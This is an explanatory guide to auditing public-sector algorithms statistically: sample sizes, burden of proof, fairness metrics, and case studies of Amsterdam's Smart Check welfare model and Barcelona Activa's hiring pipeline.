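A larger sample doesn't help if it was drawn from the wrong group of cases, such as old files that had looked suspicious. *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the UK Financial Reporting Council's standard on audit sampling, distinguishes sampling risk, which a larger sample reduces, from the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as misreading the evidence.

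### Who has to prove what

The interval of 1.8% to 3.2% includes the 3% criterion, so the same data can lead to either outcome, depending on who must prove their case. If the auditor must prove a violation, the model stays in use, because the true rate could well be 2%. It fails the audit if the agency must prove compliance, because the rate could also be 3.1%.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat this choice as a legal one, because the presumption determines who bears the burden of proof and therefore who benefits from a lack of data. Their example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. It requires the audits to be "statistically significant" but doesn't specify what the auditor should presume. If the auditor presumes compliance, an employer does best by handing over as little data as possible. Under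 that presumption, even a compliant tool could never satisfy the law, because a test can reject a presumption with statistical significance but cannot confirm it.

For a government system, the burden of proof should normally fall on the agency, because it chose to use the model, holds the records, and made the claim that the audit examines. The drawback is that some acceptable systems will fail the audit because they have too few cases, particularly in small programmes, and their agencies may have to restrict or withdraw them.

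### Samples with no failures

Some failures should be so rare that the auditor expects to find none. Suppose the benefits agency also uses a system that reads payslips and enters the applicant's income, and it claims that the system misreads fewer than 5% of them. If the true rate is p, the chance that one random payslip is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants a clean sample to be unlikely if the claim is false, say no more than 5% likely:

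(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 5%, this gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59 payslips. For 1% it is 299, and for 0.1% it is 2,995. A convenient shortcut is to divide 3 by the error limit. An auditor who accepts less certainty needs fewer cases:

| Error rate to rule out | 80% confidence | 90% confidence | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 161 | 230 | 299 |
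| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The formula does not include the number of payslips in the archive, so an auditor learns as much from 59 random payslips whether the archive holds 20,000 or two million. The auditor can use a smaller sample only when the sample would be a sizeable part of the archive.

A clean sample is a harsh test of a decent system. If the true error rate is 1%, comfortably below the 5% limit, the system still has a 45% chance of at least one misreading among 59 payslips, and so of failing. The auditor can plan to allow one failure. The chance of zero or one failures then has to be 5% or less:

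0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

Allowing one failure requires at least 93 payslips, and the system with a 1% error rate now passes about three times in four. Allowing two failures requires 124. The FRC describes the same two risks for financial controls. An auditor may believe that a control works better than it does, which is the more serious mistake because it can lead to a wrong opinion. Or the auditor may believe that it works worse than it does, which usually just causes extra work. With a benefits system, the second mistake could also deprive applicants of a faster service.

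Government auditors have used this arithmetic for a long time. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which it issues jointly with the council of US inspectors general, has auditors check 45 items and accept no deviations, or check 78 and accept one, for 90% confidence that a control fails less than 5% of the time. To test compliance with a law, the minimum is 32 items if the agency's own controls are effective and 58 if they are not. (With 58 the risk is 5.1%, hence the 59 above.)

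Auditors need to be careful when applying these figures to AI. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) points out that audit offices wrote their current standards without AI in mind. GAO generally accepts 90% because its auditors also learn about a control from interviews, observation and other tests, whereas an auditor with black-box access to a model may have little other evidence. A 5% limit that is tolerable for missing signatures on invoices would allow the payslip reader to get 1,000 of 20,000 incomes wrong every month.

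Two of the profession's rules apply here unchanged. If the agency cannot produce a file and no other evidence can replace it, the auditor counts the case as a failure. Otherwise an agency could improve its results by losing paperwork. The second rule is that an auditor who finds too many failures should not simply draw more cases and use the table again. For example, an auditor might check 59 payslips, find one error, check 34 more to reach 93, find no more errors and pass the system. This gives a system with a true error rate of 5% two chances to pass, which raises the risk of wrongly passing it from 5% to 7.5%. GAO tells auditors to consult a sampling specialist before adding cases.

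### Comparing two groups

Fairness metrics often compare two rates, each with its own uncertainty. The *disparate impact ratio* divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by that of a reference group. Suppose the agency gives same-day approval to 40% of foreign applicants and 50% of citizens. The ratio is 0.80, a common benchmark, though its legal force varies.

With 500 people in each group, the auditor first calculates the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

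s = √((1 − p₁) ÷ (n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂) ÷ (n₂p₂)) = √(0.6 ÷ 200 + 0.5 ÷ 250) = 0.071

Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × s), which is 1.149, gives the ends of the 95% interval:

0.80 ÷ 1.149 = 0.70 and 0.80 × 1.149 = 0.92

The agency treats foreign applicants less favourably, since even the top of the interval, 0.92, is below 1. But the auditor cannot tell whether the disparity is serious (a ratio of 0.70) or fairly mild (0.92). With 5,000 people in each group, the interval narrows to about 0.77 to 0.84.

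The precision of the comparison depends mainly on the size of the smaller group. If the agency has 5,000 citizens but only 50 foreign applicants, with the same two rates, the interval is 0.57 to 1.12, which includes both equal treatment and a serious gap. Adding another 50,000 citizens would barely change it. An agency that reports "no statistically significant difference" for a small group may simply have too few cases to detect one, and the people most exposed to unusual errors are often in such groups. The auditor should ask for the interval and check the end that shows the worse treatment.

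In very large groups, by contrast, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic the department analysed, including age, disability and nationality. Those disparities may be serious, but significance alone doesn't show that they are. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, reports 1.4 million advances in 2024 to 2025. With 700,000 people in each of two groups, referral rates of 5.0% and 5.1% would differ significantly. A significant gap is probably not due to chance, but a reader needs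 to know its size to judge whether it matters.

### What each kind of sample supports

All the calculations so far assume a *random sample*, in which the auditor picks cases by chance and each case has a known probability of selection. The auditor can then project the result to the whole population and state an interval.

In a *stratified sample*, the auditor divides the population into parts, called strata, and draws at random within each. The benefits agency did this when it investigated all 1,000 flagged applications and 500 of the 19,000 others. The FRC stresses that a result from one stratum applies only to that stratum. To combine the results, the auditor has to weight them by stratum size. An auditor who pooled the agency's 1,500 investigations without weighting would find 310 incorrect applications and conclude that 21% of all applications were wrong, instead of 3.4%.

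With a *judgemental sample*, the auditor chooses the cases, perhaps because they look odd or because someone complained. GAO calls this a nonstatistical selection and allows conclusions only about the items tested. An auditor can also hand-pick cases that are meant to be typical. That sample may well be representative, but nobody can calculate how far off it is, even if it contains 5,000 files. GAO has auditors record which kind of sample they used, which helps readers interpret any percentage in the report.

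Judgemental samples are good at finding faults. One payslip on which the system enters a yearly salary as monthly income is enough to prove that the fault exists. If the fault affected one payslip in a thousand, a random sample of 59 would probably miss it. If the agency answers that the case was a one-off, auditors following the FRC's standard may treat a failure in a sample as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work to show that it does not represent the rest.

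Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, worked out what an auditor can infer when using earlier results to choose each case. Such an audit can show that some sizeable group of cases falls below a required standard, but it cannot estimate average performance, because the auditor seeks out hard cases. They tried this on a language-model system that extracts facts such as housing stability from clinical notes. The system's answers matched those of human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, although it was not given the list of categories. In some of the experiments, about 20 cases were enough for a firm conclusion.

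A pass is much harder to interpret, because it shows only that the auditor's search did not find a failing group. In the simulations, auditors using weaker methods often passed systems that had one. An auditor can treat a pass as evidence that no failing group exists only if the search method would eventually find any such group.

### Testing many things, or the same thing every month

An auditor who compares four metrics across five groups makes 20 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Someone determined to find bias, or an excuse to scrap the system, can keep dividing applicants into smaller groups until a gap appears.

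The standard remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests may raise a false alarm 0.25% of the time, which keeps the risk for the whole set at or below 5% whether or not the tests are independent. The correction makes each interval about 50% wider. With rates of 40% and 50% and 500 people per group, the interval for the ratio of the two rates widens from 0.70–0.92 to 0.65–0.99, which only just excludes equal treatment. The test would no longer detect a smaller gap, or the same gap in a smaller group, so auditors should choose a few important comparisons beforehand instead of testing everything and correcting heavily.

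If the agency must prove that it meets all 20 criteria, no correction is needed. A system that breaks one criterion has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for it, however many others it passes. The correction is needed again if the agency may choose which successes to report. Cen and Alur add that reusing data in successive audits undermines the guarantees, especially when the number of audits isn't known in advance.

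An auditor who runs a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm on new data each month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Zhou and colleagues note that if the auditor instead keeps adding cases to one growing sample and tests after each, a false alarm is certain eventually.

They correct for this with an *e-process*, which works like a bet against the agency's claim. Suppose the claim is that the model flags at most 3% of honest applicants, and the auditor suspects 6%. The auditor starts with a score of 1. For each honest applicant whom the model flags, the score is multiplied by 0.06 ÷ 0.03 = 2. For each one it leaves alone, the multiplier is 0.94 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.97. If the true rate is exactly 3%, the average multiplier is:

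0.03 × 2 + 0.97 × (0.94 ÷ 0.97) = 1

If the claim is true, the bet makes no profit on average, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks it. Nine flags among the first 100 honest applicants would raise the score to about 29, enough to reject the claim. Eight flags would leave it at 14, and the auditor could continue from that score the next month.

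If a model performs well for a long time, its score falls close to zero, and a later deterioration would take a long time to trigger an alarm. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the auditor's stake among many bets that start at different times, so that some have lost little of their stake when the model starts to deteriorate.

### When the sample is too expensive

If investigating one application takes a day, one investigator would need more than thirteen years to investigate 2,995. Auditors with a small team and a few months can reasonably object that they will never have samples that large.

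Governments pay for large samples when enough money is at stake. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reports that states review about 50,000 food-stamp cases a year, an average of roughly 1,000 per state, and that it re-reviews about half of them. Even with 1,000 cases, a simple share of 6% has a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 7.5%. Under new rules that USDA describes, a state whose payment error rate is 6% or more will have to cover 5%, 10% or 15% of its benefits, in most cases as soon as October 2027. For a state close to the 6% line, which cases are sampled could affect how much it owes.

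An auditor with less money can concentrate on the riskiest strata. If handwritten payslips cause most of the errors, the auditor could check 299 of those and 59 printed ones. If neither sample contains an error, the evidence supports an upper limit on the error rate of 1% for handwritten payslips and 5% for printed ones. This takes 358 checks instead of the 598 needed to support a 1% limit for both, but the auditor learns less about the printed payslips and has to say so in the report.

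Auditing a longer period helps with small groups. Fifty foreign applicants a month add up to 600 in a year, and if the two rates stay the same, the interval for the ratio narrows from 0.57–1.12 to about 0.73–0.88. But the agency has to wait a year for the answer, and if it changes the model in the meantime, the result combines data from two systems.

Auditors can also stop early once the result is clear. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) audited models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They drew one case at a time and tested whether the rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points. One audit took 191 cases on average when the true gap was 17 points. Another took 2,349 when the gap was 9 points, and a quarter of its runs were still undecided after 4,000 cases.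 They also tested the gap in how often the models recognised actual high earners. With true gaps of about 8 points on that measure, 70% to 80% of runs were undecided. Early stopping therefore reduces the number of cases most for systems far over the limit, and little for those near it. The stopping rule has no guaranteed error rates, so an auditor who needs a guarantee would do better with an e-process.

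Other methods reduce the number of queries to the model rather than the number of investigations. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) train two stand-in models that match all the system's answers so far, one with the largest fairness gap those answers allow and one with the smallest. They then query the system on the cases where the two models differ most. In a test on a system that detects hate speech, this took 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, against 5,956 for stratified sampling. The method suits a vendor's service that charges per query, but it assumes the auditor already knows the right answer for every case in the pool. It would save very little at the benefits agency, where running the model costs almost nothing and finding out whether an applicant was honest takes a day. Labels from an automated checker, corrected using a sample of cases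 that people have checked, are more promising there.

If the budget allows only 59 investigations, the agency can make the weaker claim "fewer than 5%, with 95% confidence" instead of "fewer than 1%", and let the official who accepts the risk decide whether 5% is good enough when people's rent money is at stake. It should not keep the 1% limit in the metric record and cite 59 clean cases as proof, because a system that misreads one payslip in fifty, twice that limit, would still produce 59 clean cases 30% of the time.

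## Measuring fairness between groups

An auditor can compare two groups by calculating the same rate for each, with an interval around it. The choice of rate matters because a model's results can be equal for the two groups on one rate and very unequal on another.

Our benefits agency also runs a rent-support scheme, and last year 3,000 parents and 3,000 people without children applied to it. Parents have more to declare, such as childcare costs and maintenance payments, so 20% of their applications are incorrect, compared with 10% of the others. For simplicity, we assume that investigators checked all 6,000 applications, including those the model did not flag.

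| | Parents | No children |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Incorrect | 600 | 300 |
| Incorrect and flagged | 420 | 210 |
| Correct and flagged | 280 | 140 |
| All flagged | 700 | 350 |

The auditor can compare the groups in four main ways. For the disparate impact ratio, the favourable outcome here is to escape a flag.

| Measure | Formula within each group | Parents | No children | Harm it detects |
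|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of favourable outcomes, for the disparate impact ratio | Not flagged ÷ all | 76.7% | 88.3% | One group gets the good outcome less often, for whatever reason |
| False positive rate | Correct and flagged ÷ all correct | 11.7% | 5.2% | Honest people in one group face more investigations |
| False negative rate | Incorrect and not flagged ÷ all incorrect | 30% | 30% | The model overlooks more of the people it should find in one group |
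| Precision | Incorrect and flagged ÷ all flagged | 60% | 60% | Flags against one group are less reliable |

The model passes on precision and the false negative rate. It does badly on the false positive rate, since an honest parent is more than twice as likely to be investigated as an honest applicant without children. The disparate impact ratio is 76.7 ÷ 88.3 = 0.87, above the common benchmark of 0.80.

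The 0.87 ratio of favourable outcomes is misleading because the model flags parents twice as often as non-parents. When most people in both groups are not flagged, the ratio stays close to 1 despite such a difference. A model that flagged 20% of parents and nobody else would still score 0.80. When the harmful outcome is the rarer one, auditors should also compare how often it happens to each group.

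### Where the 0.80 benchmark comes from

The four-fifths benchmark began in American hiring. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures date from 1978, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, applies them to employers. Under the EEOC's 2024 text, if the selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, enforcement agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact.

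Even in hiring, 0.80 was never a strict limit. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at data from a longer period. The guidelines do not cover age discrimination, disability discrimination or decisions about benefits. Galdón-Clavell (2026) notes in *Applied and Filtered* that neither EU nor Spanish law has an equivalent number, although both recognise indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A European auditor can use 0.80 to decide where to look more closely, but not to establish that a system complies with the law.

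A known pass mark also affects which audit results organizations publish. Galdón-Clavell cites research on New York City's law on hiring tools in which only 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit report, and 96% of the posted audits had ratios above 0.80. Employers with worse results may have chosen not to post them.

The American benchmark is being withdrawn. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend the Civil Rights Act or remove claims by private parties or under state law. The EEOC then planned to rescind the guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 to take effect in January 2027. According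 to the National Law Review, rescinding them would not change how other agencies apply them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

An agency can still put 0.80 in a metric record as its own criterion if it gives its own reason for the number. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which wrote the Justice Department's opinion, would require plaintiffs to show that the practice itself caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. The 1978 guidelines instead make the employer search for alternatives. Under either approach, if an auditor trains a second model on the same data and it works as well with a smaller gap, that result is more useful evidence than the ratio alone.

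### Why the measures conflict

Any model with the same precision and the same false negative rate in both groups would have produced the rent-support model's gap in false positives, so the gap is not due to a flaw in the model's design.

Let p be the *base rate*, the share of a group's applications that are incorrect. Let FNR be the false negative rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) another name for precision. In a group of N people, pN applications are incorrect and the model catches pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of honest people flagged, and dividing by the (1 − p)N honest people in the group gives the false positive rate:

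FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3, the last two terms are the same for both groups. Only the base rate differs:

parents: 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7 = 11.7%

no children: 0.1/0.9 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7 = 5.2%

To lower the parents' false positive rate to 5.2%, the agency would have to change either the model's precision for parents or the share of their incorrect applications it misses. If precision stayed at 60%, the model would have to miss 69% of those applications instead of 30%. If it still missed 30%, precision would have to rise to 77%, and a flag against a parent would then be more likely to be correct than a flag against anyone else.

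The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes. Neither is likely, though an auditor should ask whether the base rates really differ. If investigators search parents' bank statements more thoroughly, they will find more small overpayments among parents, and part of the difference between 20% and 10% will come from the extra searching.

### Naming one measure in advance

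Because the measures conflict, the metric record has to specify one of them and its acceptance criterion before the test. The agency can report the others too, without promising to equalise them across groups.

Equal outcomes, measured by the disparate impact ratio, fit the law on indirect discrimination most closely, since such complaints start from a difference in results. The ratio also does not depend on investigators' findings, which may be biased. But the agency in our example could equalise the flags by picking another 350 applicants without children at random. About 338 of them would be honest, and investigating them would help no parent. The Justice Department similarly objects that an employer under pressure to get the totals right may start choosing people by race.

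The case for equal false positive rates is that honest applicants should not face a higher risk of investigation because other people in their group make mistakes. This case is strongest where the investigation itself does harm, for instance by delaying someone's rent money. If the agency can only equalise the rates by setting a different score threshold for each group, it would be treating people differently because of a protected trait, which may be unlawful even when the aim is fairness.

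Equal false negative rates matter most when a system is used to offer help. If a model is used to find families who qualify for a grant but have not claimed it, it harms the families it misses. When a fraud model misses a case, the agency mainly loses money.

When precision is equal, a flag is as likely to be correct for a parent as for a non-parent, so an investigator has equally good grounds for opening either file. The agency can calculate precision from flagged cases alone. But equal precision does little to protect the honest parents in our example, who are more than twice as likely to be flagged as honest non-parents even though the model's precision is the same for both groups.

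For fraud screening, the false positive rate should probably come first, because the people it counts have done nothing wrong and bear most of the harm. The agency can measure it only if its random sample of unflagged applications covers both groups. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), which gives Dutch advice on selecting welfare recipients for re-examination, also recommends using random samples alongside risk profiles.

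### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam named its fairness measure in advance. From 2019, the city developed Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and had the city run tests on real outcomes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the method and results.

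The model scored each application on 15 features, including assets and the number of addresses on file, and sent any application scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that the designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity.

The city chose to equalise the *false positive share*, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group, honest or not. It reasoned that wrongful investigations are a burden that groups should share evenly. It rejected a measure equivalent to precision because it thought that measure focused too much on efficiency. The false positive share is also practical, because an agency that knows the size of each group can calculate it by investigating only the flagged cases.

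Lighthouse published these figures for the original model, with precision converted here from its complement:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The model favours non-Dutch applicants on precision, because flags against them were right more often. But they were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged on the city's measure, which divides wrongful flags by everyone in the group, and 70% more likely on the false positive rate, which divides them only by those labelled not worth investigating. The figures imply that staff gave that label to only 40% of non-Dutch applicants, against 53% of Dutch applicants, which is why the city's measure shows a smaller gap. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.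 If staff had been too quick to label non-Dutch applicants as suspicious, some wrongful flags would have been counted as correct, and the true gap would be wider on every measure of false positives.

The city ran its first full test in 2022 on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also measured its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

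To correct the model, the data scientists *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Suppose the training file holds 1,000 Western applicants, 500 of them marked as worth investigating, and 1,000 non-Western applicants, 600 of them marked. Overall, 55% are marked, so the weights should give each group a total of 550 marked cases and 450 unmarked ones. Each marked case counts as 1.1 cases if the applicant is Western and about 0.92 if not. Each unmarked case counts as 0.9 or 1.125, respectively. The model is then trained on data with no overall link between nationality and being marked. These weights are invented, but the city adjusted its data in the same directions.

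On the test data, it almost eliminated the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in precision grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not checked. The formula shows that the measures cannot all be equal between groups when base rates differ and the model makes mistakes, but a better model could still narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse therefore slightly overstates the problem when it describes a game of whack-a-mole in which less bias on one measure always means more on another.

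In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying the applications that should be flagged. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants.

The training data may explain part of the failure. More than half of the training cases were labeled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A threshold set on that data would flag too many people, though the city could have raised it. Lighthouse could not explain the reversal as easily. Chance may have contributed. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 20% of them against 16.4% of the men, the 95% interval for that 22% relative difference would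 run from about −1% to +50%. With a pilot of that size, the city could not have shown that the model was fair either.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He wanted about twelve more months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

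If the burden of proof lies with the agency, stopping the pilot was the right decision. But as Loek Berkers, one of the model's data scientists, pointed out, this sent applicants back to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured and not corrected. An audit that compares a model only with perfect equality would miss this, so the existing process needs the same test, preferably on the same applications. Accounts of the pilot differ on whether that happened. The Pulitzer Center's article describes caseworkers reviewing the applications in parallel, while Lighthouse reports that the model had fully replaced them.

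In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates asked the city to drop the project for reasons that had little to do with error rates. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was disproportionate. No measure of fairness between groups can settle that objection, because even if wrongful investigations were spread evenly across groups, there could still be too many of them.

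The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, marks the model as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists as advantages that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff. An auditor who relied on the entry would be using results from before the pilot.

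### Barcelona Activa's hiring pipeline

Smart Check made one decision about each application. Many public systems pass people through several stages, and an unfair gap can open at any of them. In August 2026 Galdón-Clavell, of the audit firm Eticas, published an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city council's development agency, which finds candidates for employers. The data cover about 497,000 pipeline entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. The process has seven stages:

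1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform whose vendor did not share its matching logic.
5. The platform returns a set of profiles.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

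In aggregate, the results look fair to men and women. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. Their hiring rate was about 0.93 times that of men. Under the American guidelines, an inquiry would usually have ended there, because enforcement agencies do not normally expect an employer to examine the parts of a process whose "bottom line" shows no adverse impact. The figure for hires is also less reliable than it looks, because Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect data on what happens after it sends a shortlist to an employer.

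The shortlists tell a different story once the audit divides them by type of job and type of candidate:

| Comparison | Shortlisting rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, salary below €15,000 | 9.53% and 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Women and men, €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% and 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Women and men, above €24,000 | 6.74% and 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Women and men, part-time jobs | 12.12% and 11.74% | 1.032 |
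| Women and men, full-time jobs | 9.00% and 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Non-binary candidates and men | 3.51% and 11.89% | 0.295 |

Women did as well as men in low-paid and part-time work and worse in jobs with better pay or longer hours. The platform and analysts matched women to vacancies with a minimum salary that was on average €1,147 lower than for men. This minimum was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors, so differences between sectors do not fully explain the gap. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted.

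The ratio of 0.295 for non-binary candidates is based on 285 entries, about ten of which led to a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell treats it as indicative only. The usual confidence interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.54, still well below 0.80. The true uncertainty is larger, because one candidate can account for many entries. A candidate matched to twenty vacancies contributes twenty entries that probably succeed or fail together, so the 285 entries carry less information than 285 separate candidates would.

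The audit found no candidates aged 55 or over at any stage, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The ratios in the table could not show this, because a group with no members has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell found the gap by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics. Older people may never have registered, or analysts may have screened them out with the platform's age filter, whose use nobody records. Someone may also have removed these candidates from the data before the auditors received it, in which case the gap would be stronger evidence about the agency's records than about its treatment of older people.

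Other results are harder to rely on. Analysts shortlisted 10.27% of Spanish candidates, 5.80% of candidates from other EU countries and 6.48% of non-EU candidates, but the data don't cover language skills or whether Spain recognises the foreign candidates' qualifications. The audit also reports that the non-EU group had 242 people and that 0.077% of them were sent on to employers. These figures are inconsistent, since one person out of 242 is about 0.4%. An auditor at Barcelona Activa should ask for the underlying counts before acting on either figure.

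The share of women among those hired results from the whole process, including the employers' choices, and the auditors found disparities within that share when they broke the figures down. Galdón-Clavell argues that a model-only audit would have found just the aggregate parity and passed the system, but this confuses the outcome of the whole process with a test of the software. To test the software alone, an auditor might submit pairs of profiles that differ only in sex and compare where TalentClue ranks them.

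Such a test could have caught a biased ranking, but it would have missed the keywords analysts chose, how they used the age and sex filters, the drop in women's share between matching and shortlisting, and the absence of everyone over 55. The pipeline audit shows where gaps appear but cannot separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the pool of candidates, especially without data on qualifications or experience. Barcelona Activa would need both kinds of test, and a log of searches, to know what to fix.

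The audit's result would also have depended on its date. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates also halved, from about 18% to 9%, which would have halved the gap even if the ratio between men's and women's rates had stayed the same. The rest of the fall looks like a real improvement in that ratio, though the data do not show what caused it.

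### When nobody recorded the trait

Gender is missing from 24.0% of the Barcelona records and country of origin from 14.5%. The 24.0% may refer to candidates' profiles. It cannot refer to the 497,000 entries, because the audit counts more than 240,000 men and 240,000 women among them. Gaps of this size can reverse a finding. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidates, 30 of 380 known women and 38 of 380 known men are shortlisted, a ratio of 0.79. The other 240 candidates, 22 of whom are shortlisted, did not state their gender. If half of the 240 are women and half are men, and 16 of the 22 are women, the ratio for everyone is 1.05. If only 6 are women, it is 0.67. An auditor should calculate both extremes before applying the ratio for known cases to everyone.

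Agencies sometimes lack data on a group because of the law. European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation more tightly than data on sex, age or nationality, so an agency may be able to test for bias against foreigners but not against citizens from an ethnic minority. The EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows the more restricted data to be used in narrow circumstances to detect and correct bias, but does not require anyone to collect them.

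American employment guidelines remove the incentive for employers to avoid collecting demographic data. If an employer has not kept the required records and employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest, the EEOC allows enforcement agencies to infer adverse impact from the missing data. Auditors similarly count a lost file as a failure. But in July 2026 the EEOC proposed to end the reports in which employers break down their workforce by race and sex. Auditors would then lose a source of comparison, at least for employers that stop collecting the data once it is no longer required.

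#### Proxies

If the agency does not hold the trait, the auditor can estimate it from something the agency does hold, such as a surname or a postcode. Suppose the model wrongly flags 6% of honest foreign applicants and 3% of honest citizens. The auditor sorts applicants by surname. Of those labelled foreign, 70% really are, and of those labelled citizens, 10% are in fact foreign. If the errors in labelling have nothing to do with the flags, the auditor will measure:

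labelled foreign: 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 3% = 5.1%

labelled citizen: 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 3% = 3.3%

The true ratio is 2.0, but the auditor finds 1.5, because mixing the groups makes them look more alike.

Using postcode as a proxy can produce the opposite error and overstate the gap between groups. Suppose two districts have the same number of honest applicants, of whom 70% are foreign in the first and 10% in the second. The model uses only the district, and wrongly flags 6% of honest people in the first and 3% in the second, whatever their nationality. An auditor who uses the district as a proxy for nationality finds a ratio of 2.0. The true ratio between foreigners and citizens is 1.5, because many citizens live in the first district and share its higher rate. Auditors should therefore be wary of a proxy that is also an input to the model, and should check any proxy against a sample of people whose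 trait they know.

Another approach does not use named groups. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used an unsupervised tool to examine a profile for checking student grants. Such a tool gathers similar files into clusters and looks for a cluster that the model treats worse than the rest. It can find combinations that nobody thought to test, such as young people on vocational courses who live near their parents. But a cluster is not a protected group, and somebody still has to find out who is in it. The tool could also miss a minority that the model treats badly if the minority's members are spread thinly over all the clusters.

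#### Linkage by a statistics office

A national statistics office often holds the data on personal traits that an agency lacks. The agency sends the office a file of identifiers, model flags and outcomes. The office matches the file to its population data and returns a table of counts for each group, so nobody at the agency learns any individual's background. A follow-up study to the Dutch student-grant audit used this method with CBS, the national statistics office.

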